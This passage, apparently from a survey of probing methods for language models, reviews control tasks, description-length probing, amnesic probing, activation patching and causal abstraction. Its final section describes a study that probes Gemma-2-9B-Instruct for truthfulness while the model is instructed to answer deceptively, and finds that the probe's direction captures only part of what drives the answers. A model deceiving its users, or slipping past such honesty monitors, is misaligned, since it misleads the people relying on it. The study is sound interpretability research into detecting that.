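The same theory also creates a problem for probing, because it implies that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof assumes that BERT never gives two words in different sentences exactly the same vector, which is almost certain when the entries are real numbers. One could then in principle recover the sentence S from the vectors, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions:

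I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all three are equal. With a perfect probe, even the gain from using BERT's vector for a word instead of the word alone would only measure how much context matters in the language, and would reveal nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues still ran the experiment, in eleven languages. In place of a control task they used a control function, c, which replaces BERT's vector for a word with one that ignores the sentence. They defined the gain as

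gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

For English part-of-speech tags, the initial uncertainty H(T) was 3.61 bits. A strong probe reduced this to 0.39 bits using fastText, a set of ordinary word vectors, and to 0.23 bits using BERT. BERT's advantage over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In labeling the grammatical relation between two linked words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

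In Turkish, BERT's measured gain over fastText for part of speech was −0.13 bits. The theory rules out negative gains, because BERT's vector for a word also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to limited training data, which left the probe on BERT further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText. This means that the scores of even the strongest probes they could train depended both on mutual information and on how easily a probe could learn from a given amount of data.

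*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) traces such conflicts to the definition of mutual information, which assumes the true probabilities are known. Under that definition, even labelled examples add no information, although training a probe requires them.

Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT may still make grammatical information easier to extract, and they urged researchers to define "easier" properly. Such a definition has to limit the probe or its data, which brings back part of what Hewitt and Liang wanted. Belinkov writes that later in 2020, Pimentel and different co-authors argued that researchers should report how a probe's accuracy changes with its complexity, and should prefer probes that are both simple and accurate.

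### How different the two controls are

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two sides were closer than they seemed. Combining the two equations for I(T; R) and the loss gives

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

Because H(T) is fixed by the task, a low loss can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that closely fits the true probabilities. Hewitt and Liang wanted to tell these apart. Zhu and Rudzicz then rewrote selectivity in terms of loss instead of accuracy. When this version is used to estimate I(T; R), its error is the KL term on the real task minus the KL term on the control task, plus a constant. The error in Pimentel and colleagues' gain has the same form. If a probe fits the real task and the control about equally well, both errors are small, and the two criteria should favour much the same probes.

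The case for the near-equivalence of selectivity and gain rests on the algebra, because the experimental support is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 different settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other loss, correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison mostly suggests that all of these rankings are noisy.

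The algebra assumes that the random labels are independent of the representations. In Hewitt and Liang's control task they are not, because each word type keeps its random tag and the representation reveals the word type. This dependence shifts the difference in loss by the same amount for every probe on a given representation, so selectivity still ranks the probes in the same order, but the difference no longer estimates I(T; R). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered a related problem. Its prompt-based probe had the lowest selectivity of the three probes, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributed this conflict to the assumption that making labels random keeps a representation from encoding them.

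### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had meanwhile proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property from representations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations of a list of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions need few bits. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate it.

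Online coding includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first few tags without any probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible tags. Both of them then train the same probe on those tags. Alice uses it to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has the whole list. If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, and so on, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total is

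online code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ over blocks i log₂ p_i(the tags in the next block)

In an invented example, Alice sends the tags for 16 words in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8, and each word has one of 4 possible tags. The probe learns the real tags quickly and random control tags slowly. For simplicity, it gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

| Words sent | Words the probe has trained on | p for real tags | Bits for real tags | p for control tags | Bits for control tags |
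|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | 0.25 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.25 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.25 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.71 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.35 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.84 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 0.50 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Total | | | 10 | | 22 |

Without a probe, encoding all 16 tags would take 16 × 2 = 32 bits. With one, the real tags compress to 10 bits and the control tags only to 22. A probe trained on all 16 words might predict both sets of tags perfectly, so its final accuracy would not show this difference. The code length does, because it counts how badly the probe predicted tags before it had trained on all the words.

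Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is the word vectors before any context is added. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
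| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was about 75% longer. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and depths of probe at this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. When they retrained with a different random seed, the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy could change, but their ranking by code length stayed the same.

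They also used a second method, the variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes the units the probe can do without. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control tags. Hewitt and Liang had searched for a suitable probe size by hand, whereas this method finds one during training.

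Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. An exception among the seven tasks they tried was coreference on layer 2, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). The online code was still shorter for the trained one.

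This provides a numerical measure of how easily information can be extracted, which Pimentel and colleagues had found missing. The measure still depends on the kind of probe and on the dataset, and a short code doesn't show that the model uses the property. Code length and use may be related, though. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when its description length indicated that it was easy to extract.

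### Properties a model has no reason to keep

All of these controls try to establish what a representation contains. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) tested whether a probe can find a property that is useless for the model's own task. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in this set, it couldn't help a model tell the three answers apart. They built similar control datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

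They trained LSTMs on each control dataset and on an equally large random sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for the property. The words that carried the property were different in the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising words could not explain a high score. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for one type of LSTM, where guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property held constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property held constant |
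|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant barely changed the probe's scores, but starting the LSTM from word vectors pretrained on other text did. An early study that found tense in an inference model might therefore have measured information already in the word vectors, rather than anything the model learned from inference. Even with random word vectors, though, the scores stayed above 50% and were about the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

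Ravichander and colleagues then built a simple task that they could fully control. A network read two strings of a's and b's and judged whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c, which had nothing to do with the answer, into a random half of the strings. The network got every answer right, and a probe trained on its representations could detect whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, against 50.2% for guessing. They also trained the network to hide the c from an opposing classifier. A new probe still found the c in at least 94% of cases, however strongly they applied this pressure.

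These experiments show that a probe can find a property that the model doesn't need for its task. They don't establish how often this happens in large language models, because the networks were LSTMs with a narrow task, and smaller ones kept less irrelevant information than larger ones. A model that has to predict the next word of any text has an obvious use for tense. Ravichander and colleagues still saw a role for probing when someone plans to use a model's representations for a new task, since it then matters what the representations contain, not how it got there.

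### Syntax in nonsense sentences

A probe may also succeed by detecting a different property from the one it is meant to detect. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, suspected this of probes that recover parse trees, such as Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. In "Dogs chase small cats", a probe could link "dogs" to "chase" because dogs often chase things, without using any information about grammar. Linguists have long distinguished grammar from meaning with sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which makes no sense but can still be parsed.

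Hall Maudslay and Cotterell went further by replacing ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives in the test sentences of an English treebank with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They added the right endings, so that a plural noun became a plural pseudoword. "The dogs chased the small cats" might become "The plims gronched the smarl threets". The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do as well as before.

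Two probes were trained on normal sentences and tested on both the normal and nonsense versions, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT). For the probe that learns to rebuild the parse tree as a parser would, the share of true links recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences. It still beat every baseline, and on BERT its lead over word vectors with no context remained large, at 20.4 points.

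The structural probe did worse. It was scored by the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances between words in the tree. The baseline ignored the words and guessed the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over it shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour. A baseline can do this well partly because the task is so simplified. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees when the direction and type of the links are ignored, but more than a billion when they are included.

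Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that "no existing probing work has rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax". They did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, nor would their results support that. Because the probes were trained on meaningful sentences, they may have come to rely on meaning even where the vectors also held purely grammatical information. Testing this would require training probes on nonsense as well, but there weren't enough pseudowords. The models may also have processed strings they had never seen poorly. Still, BERT kept a large lead under one of the two probes, and this is better evidence for syntax than any score on normal text because meaning can't explain it.

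### Belinkov's review

Belinkov reviewed this work in a 2021 preprint, published in the journal Computational Linguistics in 2022. The review makes five criticisms of probing. One, which applies to most of the experiments above, is that a probe's score means little without comparisons, such as a random network, a control task or an upper limit. Another is that researchers disagree about which classifier to use, and changing the classifier can change the result. The most serious is that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use. Experiments that remove a property from the activations, such as amnesic probing, directly test whether the model uses that property.

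The remaining two criticisms received less attention at the time. One was that researchers want to draw conclusions about tasks and types of network, but they test particular models trained on particular datasets, and few had studied how the choice of dataset affects the results. The other was that a probe can only look for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. This ties the work to existing annotations, which are often in English, and to the properties that linguists expect to matter. A standard probe would miss any other way a model might organise language.

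To address these problems, Belinkov advises researchers to state exactly which model, datasets and classifier they used and to set lower and upper bounds for the score. Control tasks test whether the probe has memorised word types, so they suit properties of single words, while control datasets suit properties of whole sentences. Researchers should measure the probe's complexity to learn how easy a property is to extract, and intervene to learn whether the model uses it. Some methods don't require training a probe, such as reading a parse tree off the distances between vectors. Belinkov doesn't ask every study to do all of this.

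It also admits that probing had led to few improvements in models. One example it gives is a 2020 system for answering questions about a passage. Probes and other methods had suggested that lower layers deal mostly with local patterns, so the designers had the lower layers process the question and the passage separately and only the higher layers process them together.

Belinkov still defends probing for relative claims. It is hard to say that a representation encodes syntax well in any absolute sense, but the newer controls and measures let researchers say that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. Several studies had found that simple and complex probes rank representations in the same order even when their scores differ.

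The defence is reasonable, but ELMo's two upper layers show that relative claims can also go wrong. When Hewitt and Liang probed for part of speech, the first layer had higher accuracy but the second had higher selectivity. Voita and Titov measured code length instead and found that the first layer gave the shorter code for the real tags. The measures disagree because selectivity penalises a layer from which word identity is easy to read, and code length on the real task does not. Whether that penalty is right depends on whether a tag the probe guessed from the word itself should count as grammatical information provided by the layer.

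## Intervention experiments on whether models use what probes find

Control experiments don't change the network, so they can't show whether it uses what a probe found. Around 2018, researchers began testing this with interventions. Some used probes to decide what to change. Others copied activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, which requires no probe.

### Correcting a network with its own probe

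In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a two-layer LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs, which is hard when other nouns separate the verb from its subject. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's internal state at each word. Probes on the second layer's memory averaged 91% accuracy for sentences where the network later preferred the right verb, but 65% where it preferred the wrong one. The gap already existed at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so they intervened there.

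They paused the network after the subject, measured the probe's loss for the correct label, and moved the activations h a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new h = h − η × (gradient of the probe's loss with respect to h)

They set the step size η to 0.5, and the network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. For a logistic probe the gradient is (p − z)w, so the step is parallel to the probe's weight vector and grows with the probe's error. The invented noun and verb probe from earlier had w = (1.5, 0) and gave the verb "bark" a 0.65 probability of being a noun. One step changes the first entry of the word's vector from 0.4 to −0.08, which lowers that probability to 0.47. The network's output changes only if later layers use that entry.

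The intervention raised the share of sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense versions of the sentences, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the intervention, "suggests" was clearly more probable, while the predictions for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed.

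Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes find "features that are actually used by the LSTM". The experiment is good evidence that the network responds to number information placed along the probe's direction, but weaker evidence that it relied on that direction beforehand, because the intervention supplied the right answer. Giulianelli and colleagues also didn't report a comparison with equally large changes in other directions.

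### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a network's representations instead of correcting it. If the network uses a property for its task, it should do worse without information about that property. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced to keep protected attributes out of representations.

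INLP trains a linear probe to predict the property and then deletes the direction the probe relied on. For a property with two values and a probe with weights w, the deletion is

Ph = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

Afterwards w · Ph is zero for every input, so this probe can't tell the two values apart. A property with more values has a set of weights for each one, and the projection deletes all of those directions together. One round is rarely enough, because other directions often carry part of the same information. The algorithm therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, deletes what it finds, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe came within one percentage point of always giving the most common answer. The complete removal is the product of all the projections:

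P = P_m × … × P_1 × P_0

In the invented example, the first projection sets the first entry of every vector to zero. The noun "dog" and the verb "sing" both become (0, 1), and the noun "river" and the verb "carry" both become (0, 2). No probe can then separate the nouns from the verbs, so the algorithm stops after one round.

Removing a property from BERT required deleting many more directions. Elazar and colleagues removed six properties, one at a time, from the final layer of the 12-layer version, whose vectors have 768 entries, and measured how often BERT still identified the word at each position. Deleting hundreds of directions would damage any representation, so as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. The table below gives the accuracies in per cent.

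| Property | Directions deleted | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, intact | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
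| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use. Deleting information about the 12 tags lowered accuracy by about 28 points more than deleting random directions did, and for the 45 tags the difference was 44 points. The errors were also consistent with losing part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word from BERT, as in its training, deleting the 12 tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

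Probes decoded phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but BERT apparently did not need them to predict words, since removing this information slightly improved its predictions. When the words were hidden, the removal lowered accuracy by at most about a point more than the random control did. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

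Deleting grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but random deletion lowered it nearly as much because hardly any of the vector was left. With the words hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of deletion. Elazar and colleagues counted grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, but by their own rule these results are no evidence that the model uses them.

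The paper's best-known finding is that probe accuracy did not predict the effect of removing a property. The rank correlation between them was 0.085, with a p-value of 0.87. But this calculation used only six properties and raw accuracy, which makes the named-entity probe look excellent even though it was just 7 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Ranking the probes by that margin instead gives a correlation of about 0.77 on the same published figures. Six properties are too few to show whether probe performance predicts the effect of removal, and the number of directions deleted also affects the damage. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can predict accurately.

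Elazar and colleagues also checked Tenney and colleagues' claim that BERT handles parts of speech in its early layers. With the words visible, removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction most at layer 11, by 41 points, though probes could read it at every layer. With the words hidden, the most important layers were layer 12 and the ones around layer 3. A property may therefore matter at different depths for different tasks. Later layers could rebuild much of what INLP removed. When the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers fell only 6 to 13 points short of their usual accuracy. INLP deletes only what a linear probe can find, so the network may still hold the information in another form.

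### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Giulianelli and colleagues presented their intervention as support for probing, while Elazar and colleagues presented theirs as a reason to doubt it. The difference comes mostly from what they tested. Giulianelli and colleagues studied the number of the subject, which a model needs in order to choose between "suggests" and "suggest". Elazar and colleagues tested six properties on general word prediction, which gave them a chance to find one that BERT did not need.

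The interventions also differ in what they test, since adding correct information shows whether a network can respond to it, while removing information shows whether performance depends on it. A network with two copies of the same information might respond to a change in either copy but perform just as well when one is removed. The two sets of results are compatible, because both studies found decodable properties that affect the output. Elazar and colleagues argued that a probe's accuracy alone does not show that a model uses the information, and Giulianelli and colleagues had not relied on accuracy alone.

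### Causal mediation

Some interventions do not require a trained probe. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method used to study cause and effect in fields such as medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is the indirect effect. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention step) as mediators between a model's input and its output.

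They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. For a prompt u such as "The nurse said that", they measured bias by the ratio

y(u) = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

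For the indirect effect through a neuron, the prompt still contains "nurse", but the neuron takes the value it had when the prompt contained "man":

indirect effect = y(nurse, with the neuron's value from man) / y(nurse) − 1

The researchers average this over many prompts. Continuing the example with invented numbers, suppose changing one neuron raises "he" to 4% and lowers "she" to 20%. Then y is 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.20 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 0.43. The direct effect is measured the other way around, with "man" in the prompt and the neuron kept at its value from "nurse". If y is then 12.6, the direct effect is 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89, so most of the influence in this example passes through other parts of the network.

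The average total effect across 2,873 prompts about professions was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the bias comes from training. Vig and colleagues then tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation depends on whom "she" refers to. Changing 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

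For the profession prompts, the most influential neurons were in the starting word vectors and the first layer. This partly follows from how the test works, since copying a word's whole starting vector amounts to replacing the word.

### Activation patching, step by step

The swap that measures an indirect effect is an example of activation patching. Two prompts that differ only in number show how patching works:

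1. Choose a base prompt, "The key to the cabinet", and a source prompt, "The keys to the cabinet". They should split into the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on both prompts. Save all the activations from the source run, and record an output measure m for each prompt, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
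3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the vector for "key" at layer 4, with the saved vector for "keys". Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two prompts the patch has reproduced:

share recovered = (m after patching − m for base) / (m for source − m for base)

5. Repeat for every layer and token of interest.

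Suppose m is −3 for the base and +3 for the source. If patching "key" at layer 4 gives m = 1.8, it recovers (1.8 + 3) / 6 = 80% of the difference. If the same patch at layer 10 recovers only 10%, while patching "cabinet" at layer 10 recovers 85%, the model has probably moved the grammatical number from "key" to the last token, "cabinet", between layers 4 and 10. A probe might decode the number from both positions at both layers, which would not reveal the move.

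Patching doesn't need labelled examples, and the copied vector is one the model actually produces. But patching copies everything that differs between the prompts. "Man" differs from "nurse" in more than gender, so an effect may be caused by something other than gender. Later tests found other ways patching can mislead.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can locate an influential activation without explaining what the network computes with it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore compared the network with an explicit algorithm. They made the same swap, called an interchange intervention, in both and checked whether the outputs agreed.

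Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In this hypothesized algorithm, replacing the intermediate sum 1 + 2 with the source's 4 + 5 gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers then copy the activation at L from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12. If L held only x, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the rest of the network didn't use L, it would still output 6.

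When such swaps have the same effect in the network and the algorithm for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It describes the computation with fewer variables but still predicts the effect of every swap. Correct answers alone can't establish this. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every input correctly but fails the test for one way of matching its neurons to the algorithm's variables.

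Geiger and colleagues also built a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three internal units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies only the second. A probe reads x + y perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's value never changes the answer, which shows that the network doesn't use what the probe found there.

They then fine-tuned BERT for natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Ravichander and colleagues had used, on sentences full of words such as "every", "some" and "not". BERT reached 88.5% on a difficult test set, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM. They hypothesized that BERT works out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate and combines these relations into an answer. For each phrase and each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs of them.

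No location passed on every pair, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every type of phrase, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. For the relation between the sentences' objects, the best location was in layer 4, above the adjective in the first sentence. Linear probes decoded this relation from nearly every location, and the results were much the same when scored by selectivity instead of accuracy. The swaps showed the relation affecting the answer at only a few locations.

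This is the clearest direct comparison of the two methods from that period, but BERT's training made the hypothesis easier to confirm. The training data included the phrases on their own, labelled with the relations the researchers were looking for. Without these extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to compute the intermediate steps it is taught, but gives less reason to expect them in a model trained only on ordinary text.

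Later work loosened the method. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures partial success by the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree, and also covers variables spread over many neurons. For these, the researcher translates the activations into a new set of coordinates, swaps there, and translates back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that this translation may be too entangled to give much insight into the network's behaviour, even if the formal test succeeds. The problem resembles the dispute over how complex a probe should be.

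### Whether a probe can remove one property and nothing else

Amnesic probing works only if INLP removes the intended property and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can fail to do this even under very favourable conditions. They assumed that the property and the information needed for the model's main task are held in separate entries of the representation, and that the property's entries alone are enough for a perfect probe. Standard training favours a wide gap between the two classes, so the probe may still use the main-task entries if they help separate the examples closest to its decision boundary.

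In an invented example, a vector has two entries, the first for a person's profession and the second for their gender. The main classifier's output depends only on the sign of the first entry, so it never uses gender.

| Person | Before removal (profession, gender) | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| D | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

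The sign of the second entry is enough to identify gender. But A and B are the hardest to tell apart, and for them profession lines up with gender, so the probe with the widest gap weights both entries equally, with w = (1, 1). Deleting that direction erases the professions of A and B but leaves the genders of C and D readable. The main classifier can now only guess for A and B, so someone using amnesic probing would conclude that it had been using gender.

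Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so using it would not have improved their predictions, and then applied INLP without retraining them. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property to remove was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the property and the answer were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy under the same condition.

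Elazar and colleagues' random deletions don't guard against this, because random directions aren't particularly related to the task. In a control that is more useful here, they gave BERT back the correct label for the deleted property and retrained the output step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for five of the six properties, so the missing label could explain most of the damage in those cases. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

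Repeating the projection many times may cause some of the damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection based on the average vectors of the two groups. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and disturbed the relations between other words less.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the problem for six methods. They used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the number of "boy" determines the verb and the number of "keys" should not matter. Each intervention tried to change or remove the number of the subject. Separate probes, trained on different sentences, then judged the result on two measures that run from 0 to 1. Completeness is how close the probe for the subject's number comes to the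 intended result, which is certainty about the new value after a change and an even split after a removal. Selectivity is how little the intervention alters what a probe predicts about the other noun. Reliability combines the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The formula gives a low score to a method that fails on either measure, so a method that changes nothing scores low even though it is perfectly selective. The table gives results for four of the methods on BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable setting.

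| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | uses INLP's probes to push the vector towards the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe towards the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | deletes directions repeatedly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | searches for a small set of directions to delete | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

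With every method, stronger settings changed the subject's number more thoroughly but did more damage to the information about the other noun. Gradient methods with nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the probes can't explain why one scored so much higher. Canby and colleagues argue that the problem is removal itself, because "boy" can be changed to "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without number. Their argument also casts doubt on the removal scores, since the probes used for scoring weren't trained on vectors with number removed and may have misclassified them. Still, the comparison favours interventions that replace one value with another, as Giulianelli and colleagues did, over the deletions in amnesic probing.

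### Recent tests of the gap between decoding and use

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested whether models with more decodable syntax also have better grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

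Probe scores did not reliably predict BLiMP scores. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of parse-tree links that the structural probe recovered was associated with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Scores from a probe that also had to find the direction of each link were unrelated to BLiMP scores. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only the agreement of words such as "himself" with what they refer to was significantly related to a syntax probe's score. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning also predicted BLiMP scores on irregular verb forms.

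Agarwal and colleagues then looked at individual links that should matter, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of four difficult tests, for most models, the probe found the link but the model failed on the pair, or the reverse, in about 40% to 60% of cases, roughly what chance would produce.

These results count against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability. They are weaker evidence about whether any one model uses the syntax that probes find in it, because Agarwal and colleagues did not change any activations. A sample of 32 models may also be too small to show a modest relationship, and a model might use syntax in a form that none of the three probes could detect.

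In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened on a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively. At layer 20, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

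They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here 16,384. Each feature i has a direction d_i and, for a given input, a strength f_i. They ranked the features by how closely their directions match the probe's weights, |w · d_i|, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common. They then removed sets of features by subtracting each feature's f_i × d_i from the activations, and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

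| Removed from the activations | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that best reproduce the probe's score, counting their strength | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked highly by both the probe's weights and the model's sensitivity | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the model is most sensitive | 5.4% |
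| 16 random features | 0.8% |

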